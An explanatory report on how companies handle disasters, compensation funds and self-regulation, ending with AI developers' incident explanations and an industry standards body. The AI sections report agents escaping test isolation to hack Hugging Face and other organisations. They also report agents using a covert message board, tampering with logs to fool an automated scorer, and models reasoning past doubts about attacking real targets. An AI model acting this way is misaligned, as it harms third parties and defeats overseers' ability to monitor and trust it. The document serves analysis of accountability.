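A company that expects to settle cheaply has less reason to prevent the next disaster. However, a fund may pay many people who would not have sued, so it can cost more than the lawsuits it replaces. Dixon notes that California's electricity customers bear part of the cost of large wildfire payouts, which weakens deterrence whether the money goes through a fund or a court. No study has measured how these funds affect later safety.

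### Whether funds prevent lawsuits or laws

A release stops the person who signs it from suing, and BP's facility collected well over 100,000 of them, though it is harder to tell how many signers would otherwise have sued. The funds have not ended litigation. BP still faced a class action that cost it billions, and General Motors agreed in 2015 to pay $275 million to settle almost 1,400 further injury and death claims. In November 2025 an English court held BHP liable for the Mariana collapse in a suit by hundreds of thousands of Brazilians, although BHP said the releases some of them had signed in Brazil would reduce what it owed.

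Edison's fund is the best current test. With two months left to apply, it had received claims for only 25 per cent of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building, while more than 32,000 plaintiffs were suing. The first trial is due in late January 2027. In October a judge refused to rule out automatic liability for the property damage, and Edison responded by urging victims to use its programme instead of "lengthy and uncertain litigation", according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026).

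Edison's fund excludes insurers, so the company would still face lawsuits from them even if every resident had accepted an offer. Insurers received 40 per cent of the roughly $38 billion that utilities paid in compensation between 2017 and 2024, according to a slide prepared for California legislators (Dixon 2026, *Utilities Paid Approximately $38 Billion in Compensation Between 2017 and 2024*).

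The September 11 fund came much closer to replacing lawsuits, with about 97 per cent of eligible bereaved families taking part. But taxpayers financed it. Congress also made suing less attractive by limiting the airlines' liability in the law that created the fund, something a company cannot do for itself.

There is even less evidence on how compensation funds affect legislation. Six weeks after BP promised its $20 billion fund, the House of Representatives voted to remove the $75 million limit on oil companies' liability for spill damages, so the promise did not satisfy a majority of members. The Senate never passed the bill, but BP's fund may not have affected that outcome, because senators from oil states had other reasons to oppose the bill, including the fear that smaller companies could not get insurance.

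Edison has been asking California's legislature to change how the state deals with the costs of wildfires. A year after the fund opened, it was still waiting. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’* that Pedro Pizarro, the chief executive of Edison's parent company, warned that a delay into 2027 would have "significant and costly consequences".

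## Whether self-regulation keeps laws away

A compensation fund like BP's deals with harm already done, so it gives legislators little reason to drop a bill about future spills. A voluntary safety programme is a closer substitute for a law. Inaraja Vera (2025) discusses criticisms of such programmes in *Voluntary Regulation*, including that they discourage mandatory rules, and economists have tried to work out when to expect this.

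### A model of pre-emption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat pre-emption as a game with three stages:

1. Firms decide how much to do voluntarily.
2. The public decides whether to organise and campaign for a law, which costs time and money.
3. If the public campaigns, the government sets a mandatory rule. If not, only the voluntary measures remain.

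Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 6. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and gains a net 4. But if firms voluntarily deliver 5 of that benefit first, the law would add only 5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 5 instead of 4, and the firms avoid the stricter rule.

The firms in this model keep the public out of politics by giving it part of what it wants. Both sides can gain because nobody spends 6 on a campaign. In most economic models of this kind, a company instead keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less profitable.

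The firms could also have delivered less and still prevented a campaign. If campaigning costs 6, any amount above 4 is enough. The amount they need to deliver depends on the cost of campaigning.

| Cost of a campaign | Public's net gain from campaigning | Voluntary benefit needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Just over 8 |
| 6 | 4 | Just over 4 |
| 9 | 1 | Just over 1 |
| More than 10 | None | 0 |

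Self-regulation can leave the public worse off if firms can raise the cost of campaigning for a law, for example by challenging local laws in court or withholding information that campaigners need. Suppose a campaign would bring the public benefits worth 10, and firms raise its cost from 6 to 9. The public would then gain only 1 by campaigning, so firms can prevent a campaign by delivering slightly more than that. This leaves the public almost 3 worse off than if it had campaigned at the original cost, when it would have gained 4. The lack of a campaign is therefore weak evidence that the public is satisfied.

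A disaster probably lowers the cost of campaigning for a while, because people are already paying attention and journalists are looking for stories. If the cost falls to 2, firms have to deliver more than 8 to prevent a campaign. Once interest fades and the cost returns to 6, they could cut their programme by almost half without provoking one. The example assumes that firms keep their promises, so this problem does not arise in it.

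In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Egorov and Harstad add time and boycotts to the analysis. When a regulator is active, a firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, while activists continue a boycott to make such rules more likely. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay matters more for a chemical plant that could explode than for a minor nuisance, because people remain exposed to the danger in the meantime.

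Maxwell and colleagues also examined data on toxic chemical releases. They treated growing membership in conservation groups as a sign of a rising threat of regulation, and found that firms responded by reducing their releases.

This supports the claim that firms act when they expect a law, although they could have had other reasons. Innes and Sam (2008) list several, including avoiding liability, deterring boycotts and getting fewer inspections. A firm may also want stricter standards if they would hurt its rivals more than itself. Cutting pollution sometimes cuts costs too, as Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. The data on releases also don't show whether the firms' efforts prevented any laws.

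### Experiments on support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether voluntary action reduces the demand for a law. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group.

Malhotra (2019) describes the procedure. The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary plan and asked again. The plans varied in two ways:

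- **Depth.** Companies would make their plastic containers from 70 per cent recycled material in a deep plan, or 30 per cent in a shallow one.
- **Breadth.** Either all the companies in the industry would take part, or only half of them.

Even fairly modest plans reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. In simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases without self-regulation, 16 per cent when the whole industry adopted a shallow plan, and 4 per cent when it adopted a deep one. A shallow plan thus gave the industry about four-fifths of the political benefit of a deep one. Deep plans that only half the industry joined made little difference.

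Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". The respondents knew how much recycled material each plan promised, so the shallow plan's effect did not depend on hiding its terms. But few people know whether 30 per cent is a lot. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies may need to audit companies' activities and explain the results to the public.

These experiments are more relevant to legislation than most research on corporate apologies, because some of the subjects were officials. But they leave out much of a real political fight, in which campaigners would attack a weak plan and reporters would find companies that had broken their promises. People may also be less forgiving after a disaster that killed thousands than when they are thinking about packaging. The simulated percentages are best used to compare the plans, not to forecast how often an industry would defeat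 a bill.

Voluntary action could also increase support for a law. For example, a company that adopts a safety measure shows that the measure is affordable, which makes it harder for its competitors to argue that a law would ruin them. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, discuss both this possibility and the usual one, that voluntary action reduces support for a law, using practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs.

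If broad participation matters as much as Malhotra and colleagues found, INPO should offer its industry better political protection than Responsible Care, because every reactor owner has joined INPO. But the government still imposed new rules on reactors after Three Mile Island.

### The right-to-know law after Bhopal

The chemical industry tried to pre-empt new laws within weeks of the Bhopal disaster in December 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety* reports that by February 1985 Monsanto, a large chemical company, had offered safety data on its products to anyone who asked. The Chemical Manufacturers Association said that 90 per cent of the firms it had surveyed had begun intensive audits of their safety, transport and pollution programmes. In March, according to *Industry's voluntary program*, the association began a long-term programme to improve emergency planning with communities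 near chemical plants.

The association also argued that Bhopal was an exception. Geraldine Cox, its technical director, called chemicals "the safest industry in the United States". In 1983, 5.5 of every 100 chemical workers had a job-related injury or illness, compared with 10 in manufacturing as a whole. Representatives James Florio and Henry Waxman objected that these figures left out the danger to people living near the plants. Cox thought existing federal rules might need only fine-tuning.

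The industry had beaten Florio's and Waxman's proposals for extra controls the year before. But more than 40 cities and about 20 states already had laws requiring companies to tell workers or the public which chemicals they held. The Ohio cities of Akron and Canton passed such laws within days of Bhopal. In the terms of the model, campaigners had already done much of the work needed for a national campaign.

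Industry groups also tried to make campaigning harder. Chemical companies challenged New Jersey's right-to-know law in court, and in January 1985 a federal judge ruled that a weaker federal rule overrode the law's provisions for workers. The ruling would have stopped other states from passing tougher laws on what companies had to tell workers, but states could still pass laws on what companies had to tell the public.

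The government also considered a voluntary approach. In November 1985 the EPA announced one for local emergency planning, although California had just made such plans compulsory, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Congress chose a compulsory approach instead. On 10 December the House voted 212 to 211 for an amendment that would also require companies to report routine emissions of chemicals that cause long-term harm, such as cancer, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund*.

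The amendment passed by one vote, so slightly more goodwill towards the industry could have changed the result. Defeat would have weakened the House bill but not killed it. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* explains that the bill already required companies to disclose the location and any emission of about 400 extremely toxic chemicals. John Dingell, who led the opposition, warned that the amendment would impose paperwork on businesses as small as the neighbourhood hairdresser. He did not rely on the industry's voluntary work to make his case.

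President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act on 17 October 1986, less than two years after Bhopal. The industry's voluntary efforts therefore did not prevent a law or delay it for long. According to *Regulation through Revelation* (2005), the act required the EPA to issue a reporting form by June 1987 and companies to report their 1987 emissions by July 1988.

Industry had more influence over the form. Russell (1988) reports in *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink* that environmental groups wanted companies to say when they released chemicals, because a few large releases can do different damage from a steady trickle. The EPA asked only for annual totals. An agency official said that industry pressure and concern about the White House budget office's reaction had influenced the decision.

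Companies also prepared to explain their emissions figures before anyone else did. According to Russell, several followed the trade association's advice and published their own interpretation, often stressing that the emissions posed little risk. Robert Kennedy, then chairman of Union Carbide, told managers that publishing the facts early "buys the opportunity to talk sense to the public about chemicals". This was counter-framing, but the companies had a fair point, because a total in pounds does not show how toxic a chemical is or how much of it reaches people.

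Many businesses didn't report at first. The EPA had expected forms from about 30,000 facilities, but by late September 1988 it had received them from about 17,200. Some of the others may not have known that the law applied to them.

The law still mattered because it created the Toxic Release Inventory, which researchers later used to study Responsible Care. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* says the inventory seemed to reduce pollution simply by making companies disclose it, which encouraged legislators to pass similar laws. Two decades later, industry-backed groups were still trying to scale back the reporting, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute.

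### The slower rules on chemical accidents

The right-to-know law made companies disclose dangers but did not set rules for running their plants safely. Those rules took much longer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, gives its account of the history in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

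After Bhopal, OSHA investigated American plants that made or used the chemical that had leaked there, and found that its standards did not specifically cover large accidental releases. It began special inspections after the 1985 leak in West Virginia, but did not propose a binding standard until July 1990. By then there had been several more disasters, including an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas that killed 24 people by OSHA's count.

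Four months later, Congress ordered OSHA to issue such a standard and listed 14 things it had to include. Companies would have to assess what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train contractors and investigate near misses. The rule took effect in May 1992, more than seven years after Bhopal. The EPA's matching rules, meant to protect people outside the plants, came out in June 1996, according to Lambrechts in *The Clean Air Act's Accidental Release Program*.

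During these years the industry was building its own programmes. American companies adopted Responsible Care in 1989, and API, the oil industry's trade association, published a recommended practice on process hazards in 1990. The timing is consistent with voluntary action delaying the rules. But OSHA also spent part of the period learning from its inspections and considering more than 175 comments and almost 4,000 pages of testimony on its proposal. The public also had some protection before the new rules. EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Enforcement* notes that the 1990 act included a general duty to prevent accidental releases, which did not depend on new regulations.

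There is better evidence that industry shaped the content of OSHA's rule. OSHA based its approach on recommendations from Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group. Much like Responsible Care, the rule would require companies to manage hazards systematically but would not prescribe particular equipment for every plant.

The approach was not necessarily a concession, because OSHA's own report on its special inspections had already concluded that detailed equipment standards could "freeze technology" and discourage companies from doing more. Chemical plants differ so much that one list of equipment would suit few of them. Unlike the voluntary code at the time, the rule also let government inspectors penalise companies that ignored it.

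### The Oil Pollution Act

Congress acted faster after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. It had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, but it passed the final version of the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against. President George H. W. Bush signed the act in August 1990, less than 17 months after the spill. The act required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a breach of the outer hull would not necessarily release oil. It also required companies to plan for a worst-case spill and raised the limits on what polluters could owe.

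The oil industry had also made voluntary offers. It planned a jointly funded organisation, which became the Marine Spill Response Corporation, to respond to large spills. According to Nash, API launched an environmental code in 1990, after an oil trade journal urged companies to rebuild public trust as a group. Nash sees such codes mainly as a defence against regulation. If API meant its code to prevent a law on oil spills, the code came too late.

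The final act contained some terms that suited the industry. It gave owners of older single-hulled tankers until as late as 2015 to stop using them in American waters. It also capped offshore operators' liability for damages at $75 million, a limit that became controversial after Deepwater Horizon. But oil and shipping companies failed to stop Congress from letting states impose stricter liability than the federal law did. This mixed outcome doesn't show that voluntary programmes, rather than ordinary lobbying or worries about cost, won the favourable terms.

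The planning requirement had less effect than its wording suggests. Government rules required the spill plans that embarrassed oil executives in 2010, so a law can pass and still change little if regulators accept a standard document.

Self-regulation may have protected oil companies better from their regulator than from Congress. API's voluntary standard for safety management systems came 17 years before the compulsory rule. A regulator can postpone a technical rule with little publicity, but members of Congress who oppose a popular bill after a disaster must do so publicly. Even when Congress acts, it may leave much of the industry's role in place, as it did with delegated certification in the 2020 aviation law.

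### Laws that nobody proposed

The laws passed after Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez are a biased sample for judging whether self-regulation pre-empts laws, because these disasters were so serious that Congress was likely to act whatever the industries did. In the model, a successful voluntary programme leaves little evidence, because nobody starts a campaign, so no legislator introduces a bill and no committee votes on one.

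Comparing industries that regulate themselves with those that do not would not show whether self-regulation keeps laws away, because industries facing little pressure have little reason to regulate themselves. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes, mostly in industries that the public distrusted.

Suppose 20 industries face a serious threat of new laws and all adopt voluntary programmes, which reduce the number that get a new law from 18 to 12. Another 80 industries face little threat and do nothing, and eight of them get a new law. A researcher who compared the groups would find new laws in 60 per cent of the industries with programmes and 10 per cent of the rest. Self-regulation would appear to attract laws, even though it had prevented six.

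To tell whether self-regulation prevented a law, researchers would need to know how likely the law was before the industry acted. Polls, draft bills and companies' internal papers can give some idea. Comparing states may also help when the same industry faces a stronger threat of regulation in some than in others. Each method can miss rules that officials considered privately and then dropped.

The electric utilities' coal-ash plan is probably one case where self-regulation pre-empted government regulation. Until the dam in Tennessee failed, people outside the industry had little reason to look into the EPA's decision to hold off on regulating.

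## How AI developers have explained their incidents

Since 2025, AI developers have blamed incidents on an employee, a customer, a misconfigured test and their own training methods. Outsiders have been able to check some of these explanations within weeks.

### The employee who changed Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who he said had added the instruction without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction.

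In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that had bypassed its review process. Even if that was true, one person could change what Grok told the public without a second person checking. xAI did not say who had made the change or why.

This time xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. These remedies fit an explanation that blames the system better than one that blames a rogue actor, because they address missing checks rather than the person.

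The new measures did not prevent a worse incident that July, when Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software update rather than an employee. The update was live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The published prompts had some value, since outsiders could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

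### Adam Raine and the terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using the product for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

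The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act. He accused the company of rushing the model to market without full testing. At the time, the case was heading for a jury trial.

Defendants usually raise every argument they have at this stage, so a court filing doesn't fully state what a company believes. But OpenAI treated a customer as the rogue actor, and its argument has the same weakness as blaming a worker who broke a rule. A breach of the terms doesn't show that the product was safe for a vulnerable teenager, a kind of user OpenAI could easily have foreseen. The 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a danger and that the conversations continued.

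OpenAI itself had acknowledged a weakness in its system on the day the family sued, writing that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month.

### OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

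In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It said it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that the main lesson was that safety had to keep pace with capabilities. It also encouraged cybersecurity teams to apply for access to its models.

The statement blamed no individual but said little about OpenAI's own decisions. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at a rival, Thinking Machines. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating, and OpenAI promised a technical report.

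Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the hack while it was happening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week pushing for a quick release of the company's latest model. On 3 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports of internal "red flags" before the breach, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*.

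### What the August reports added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). At OpenAI's request, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had also investigated the incident. They published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Together, the reports changed or filled in much of the first account.

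| | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | What was known by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | The alert came on 19 July, six days after the main breach |
| Containment | The tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents had been getting around the isolation since May |
| Motive | To obtain the answers to the test | Agents could already produce answers, and mainly wanted to fool the automated scorer |
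| Monitoring | OpenAI had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off | A monitoring system used elsewhere in the company would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach |

The most damaging new facts concerned earlier warnings. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board that agents had set up to communicate. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI shut down the affected system and repaired it. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

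As at Three Mile Island, some people had a warning that others needed. OpenAI can fairly say that the pattern is easier to see afterwards, but it described its own failure in two ways on the same day. In the summary, it admitted a mistake by writing that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report, it wrote only that they "could have", which means merely that things might have gone better.

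OpenAI also accepted that its training had contributed. It had rewarded some agents for finding loopholes, and they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's remedies followed from this account. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more powerful models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company also paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Such delays are expensive, so they are better evidence of change than an apology.

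OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an account that included warnings it had missed, and for giving outsiders about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. However, Forlini notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not disclose the instructions it had given the agents. The writer of the blog Don't Worry About the Vase complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company had reflected too little on its decisions and safety culture. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings.

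The outside investigators could not fill this gap. They spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, not why managers had let the tests continue. The period they examined began on 26 June, a month after the first warning.

### The "warning shot"

OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" in August, but journalists had already used the phrase. The day after OpenAI's admission, Kahn and Forlini (2026) published *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, which asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation.

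OpenAI's own models had broken into another company, whereas a "warning shot" normally misses and is fired by someone else. The phrase draws attention to future dangers and away from the decisions OpenAI made in May and June. OpenAI also stressed that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities, much as Union Carbide's chairman called Bhopal an industry issue.

The phrase is more than public relations. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. A company trying to avoid regulation would also take a risk by telling legislators that its technology could escape control.

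OpenAI was less convincing when it said the incident showed that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep pointed out that people had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running after the warning signs (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

### What "rogue" means when the actor is the product

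Many journalists wrote that an agent had gone rogue. Cameron (2026) also wrote, in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, that the agent "ran amok". OpenAI had used neither expression in its statement.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had simply cheated, and that letting it get so far was probably "slightly reckless". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

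The August reports fit Hobbhahn's version better. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had spent nearly all their effort on convincing the scorer that they had found the answers legitimately, including by tampering with the logs of their own actions. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others declined to take part. This behaviour went well beyond following an instruction too literally, but the evidence doesn't suggest a rebellion, because the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test.

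A company distances itself less by calling a model rogue than by calling an employee rogue. Exxon could say that its captain had broken a rule he understood, and dismiss him. But OpenAI built the model, chose what behaviour to reward, set the task and switched off the safeguards. Talk of a rogue agent could shift blame from people to the machine, the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a machine's failure.

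A model differs from an ordinary faulty product because its developers cannot predict everything it will do, which is a reason to contain and monitor it more carefully. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that tests like OpenAI's were "totally normal" but that the models had become powerful enough for failures to reach real systems. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test did not appear to be well isolated or well monitored. OpenAI should have prevented the behaviour if it was predictable and used stronger containment if it was not.

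The remedy depends on the explanation. Clearer instructions and a better-sealed test might be enough if a model merely pursued a badly defined task, but if it tended to cheat and conceal what it was doing, the developer also has to change how it trains models.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's admission. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the incidents mainly to a mistake in setting up the tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment,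 had left them online. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

The headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) gave a different impression from Anthropic's account. Anthropic had the better case on this point, because the models had used a connection that was already open. But its own report contained evidence that the set-up was only part of the problem. One model recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Another reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

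Anthropic initially judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that one of the same models had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it was supposed to have internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain those actions.

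By the end of August, Anthropic had revised its explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other was a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training could produce such behaviour by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. The model then attacked outside systems in simulations. It had not behaved as badly before this training, which is good evidence that training matters. Anthropic also drew the more flattering conclusion that its efforts to remove such tasks had probably prevented worse incidents. The experiment gives that less support, because it did not measure how well Anthropic's quality control worked compared with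 anyone else's.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found itself after missing it in its first search. It then searched 481 million records and found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The following month, it disclosed that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

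Anthropic also tightened its tests by introducing software that blocks a suspected escape and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to state what is off limits, check that tasks are solvable and monitor tests as they run. It acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies.

### How the developers spoke of each other

In its July disclosure, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and described its own incidents as "quite different". It said that it had found the incidents through its own review, that its models had not broken out of a sealed environment, that the fault was mainly operational, and that its newest model had stopped.

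Anthropic's comparison resembles the oil executives' attempt to separate themselves from BP, and some of the contrasts it drew were weak. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it later qualified its claim that the fault was mainly operational. But unlike the oil executives, Anthropic made the comparison while reporting its own failures, and it urged other developers to search their records.

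Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which makes AI coding tools, instead told Forlini that the whole industry should prepare for such incidents to become more common. METR had already documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases vary in seriousness, but they make it harder to treat any one company as the exception.

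Developers still control much of what outsiders can learn. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said its conclusions had not changed during Anthropic's review. But a company that can block criticism may use that power when the findings are worse. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The industry's planned standards body could require its members to provide that access.

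## The AI industry's plans to police itself

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. A government commission supervises FINRA, but the AI companies now intend to set up their body without one. Separately, six companies promised at the White House in September 2026 to tighten their internal controls and hire outside auditors.

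### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, licenses their staff and inspects their firms. The firms it regulates pay for it. By law, almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, order it to repay customers, and bar individuals from the industry. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm usually has to close. INPO has no comparable power over nuclear plants.

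The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

FINRA's board must have more governors from the public than from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this may not be enough, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. It also compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

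Neither FINRA nor the SEC, the government agency that oversees it, caught Bernard Madoff before his scheme collapsed in 2008. His brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. A self-regulatory body for AI could have a similar gap if it checked finished models but not the tests that developers run on unfinished ones.

### From Google's proposal to a private authority

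In June 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary 30-day review of new models. Developers could give national security agencies early access to the systems most capable of hacking, but the agencies could not approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger on 14 July. As the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, the plan had three steps:

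1. Developers would submit a model to a new US-led standards body up to 30 days before release.
2. The model would undergo tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception.
3. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved itself, it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

Hassabis published the plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked, so it was not a response to that disclosure. A review shortly before release would have come too late to stop the attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing.

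Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the companies began talking to each other before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

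Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch their safety group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Meta has not joined them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

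The industry already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research and helps its members share information and good practice. It does not inspect or punish them, so the planned authority would need different powers to do more than duplicate the Forum's work.

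### What the companies have not decided

The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that nobody has specified the authority's enforcement powers.

Penalties would need to be large to change a frontier developer's behaviour. Suppose a month's delay for safety tests costs a company $300 million, and the authority catches half of the companies that skip the tests. A fine would have to exceed $600 million to make skipping them unprofitable. Expulsion might cost even more if customers or insurers insisted on membership, but no law requires a developer to join.

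Without a government supervisor, the authority would also find it harder to impose penalties legally. Antitrust law could restrict the authority, as it restricted the chemical industry's association. FINRA has much more protection because Congress authorised its role and the SEC oversees it.

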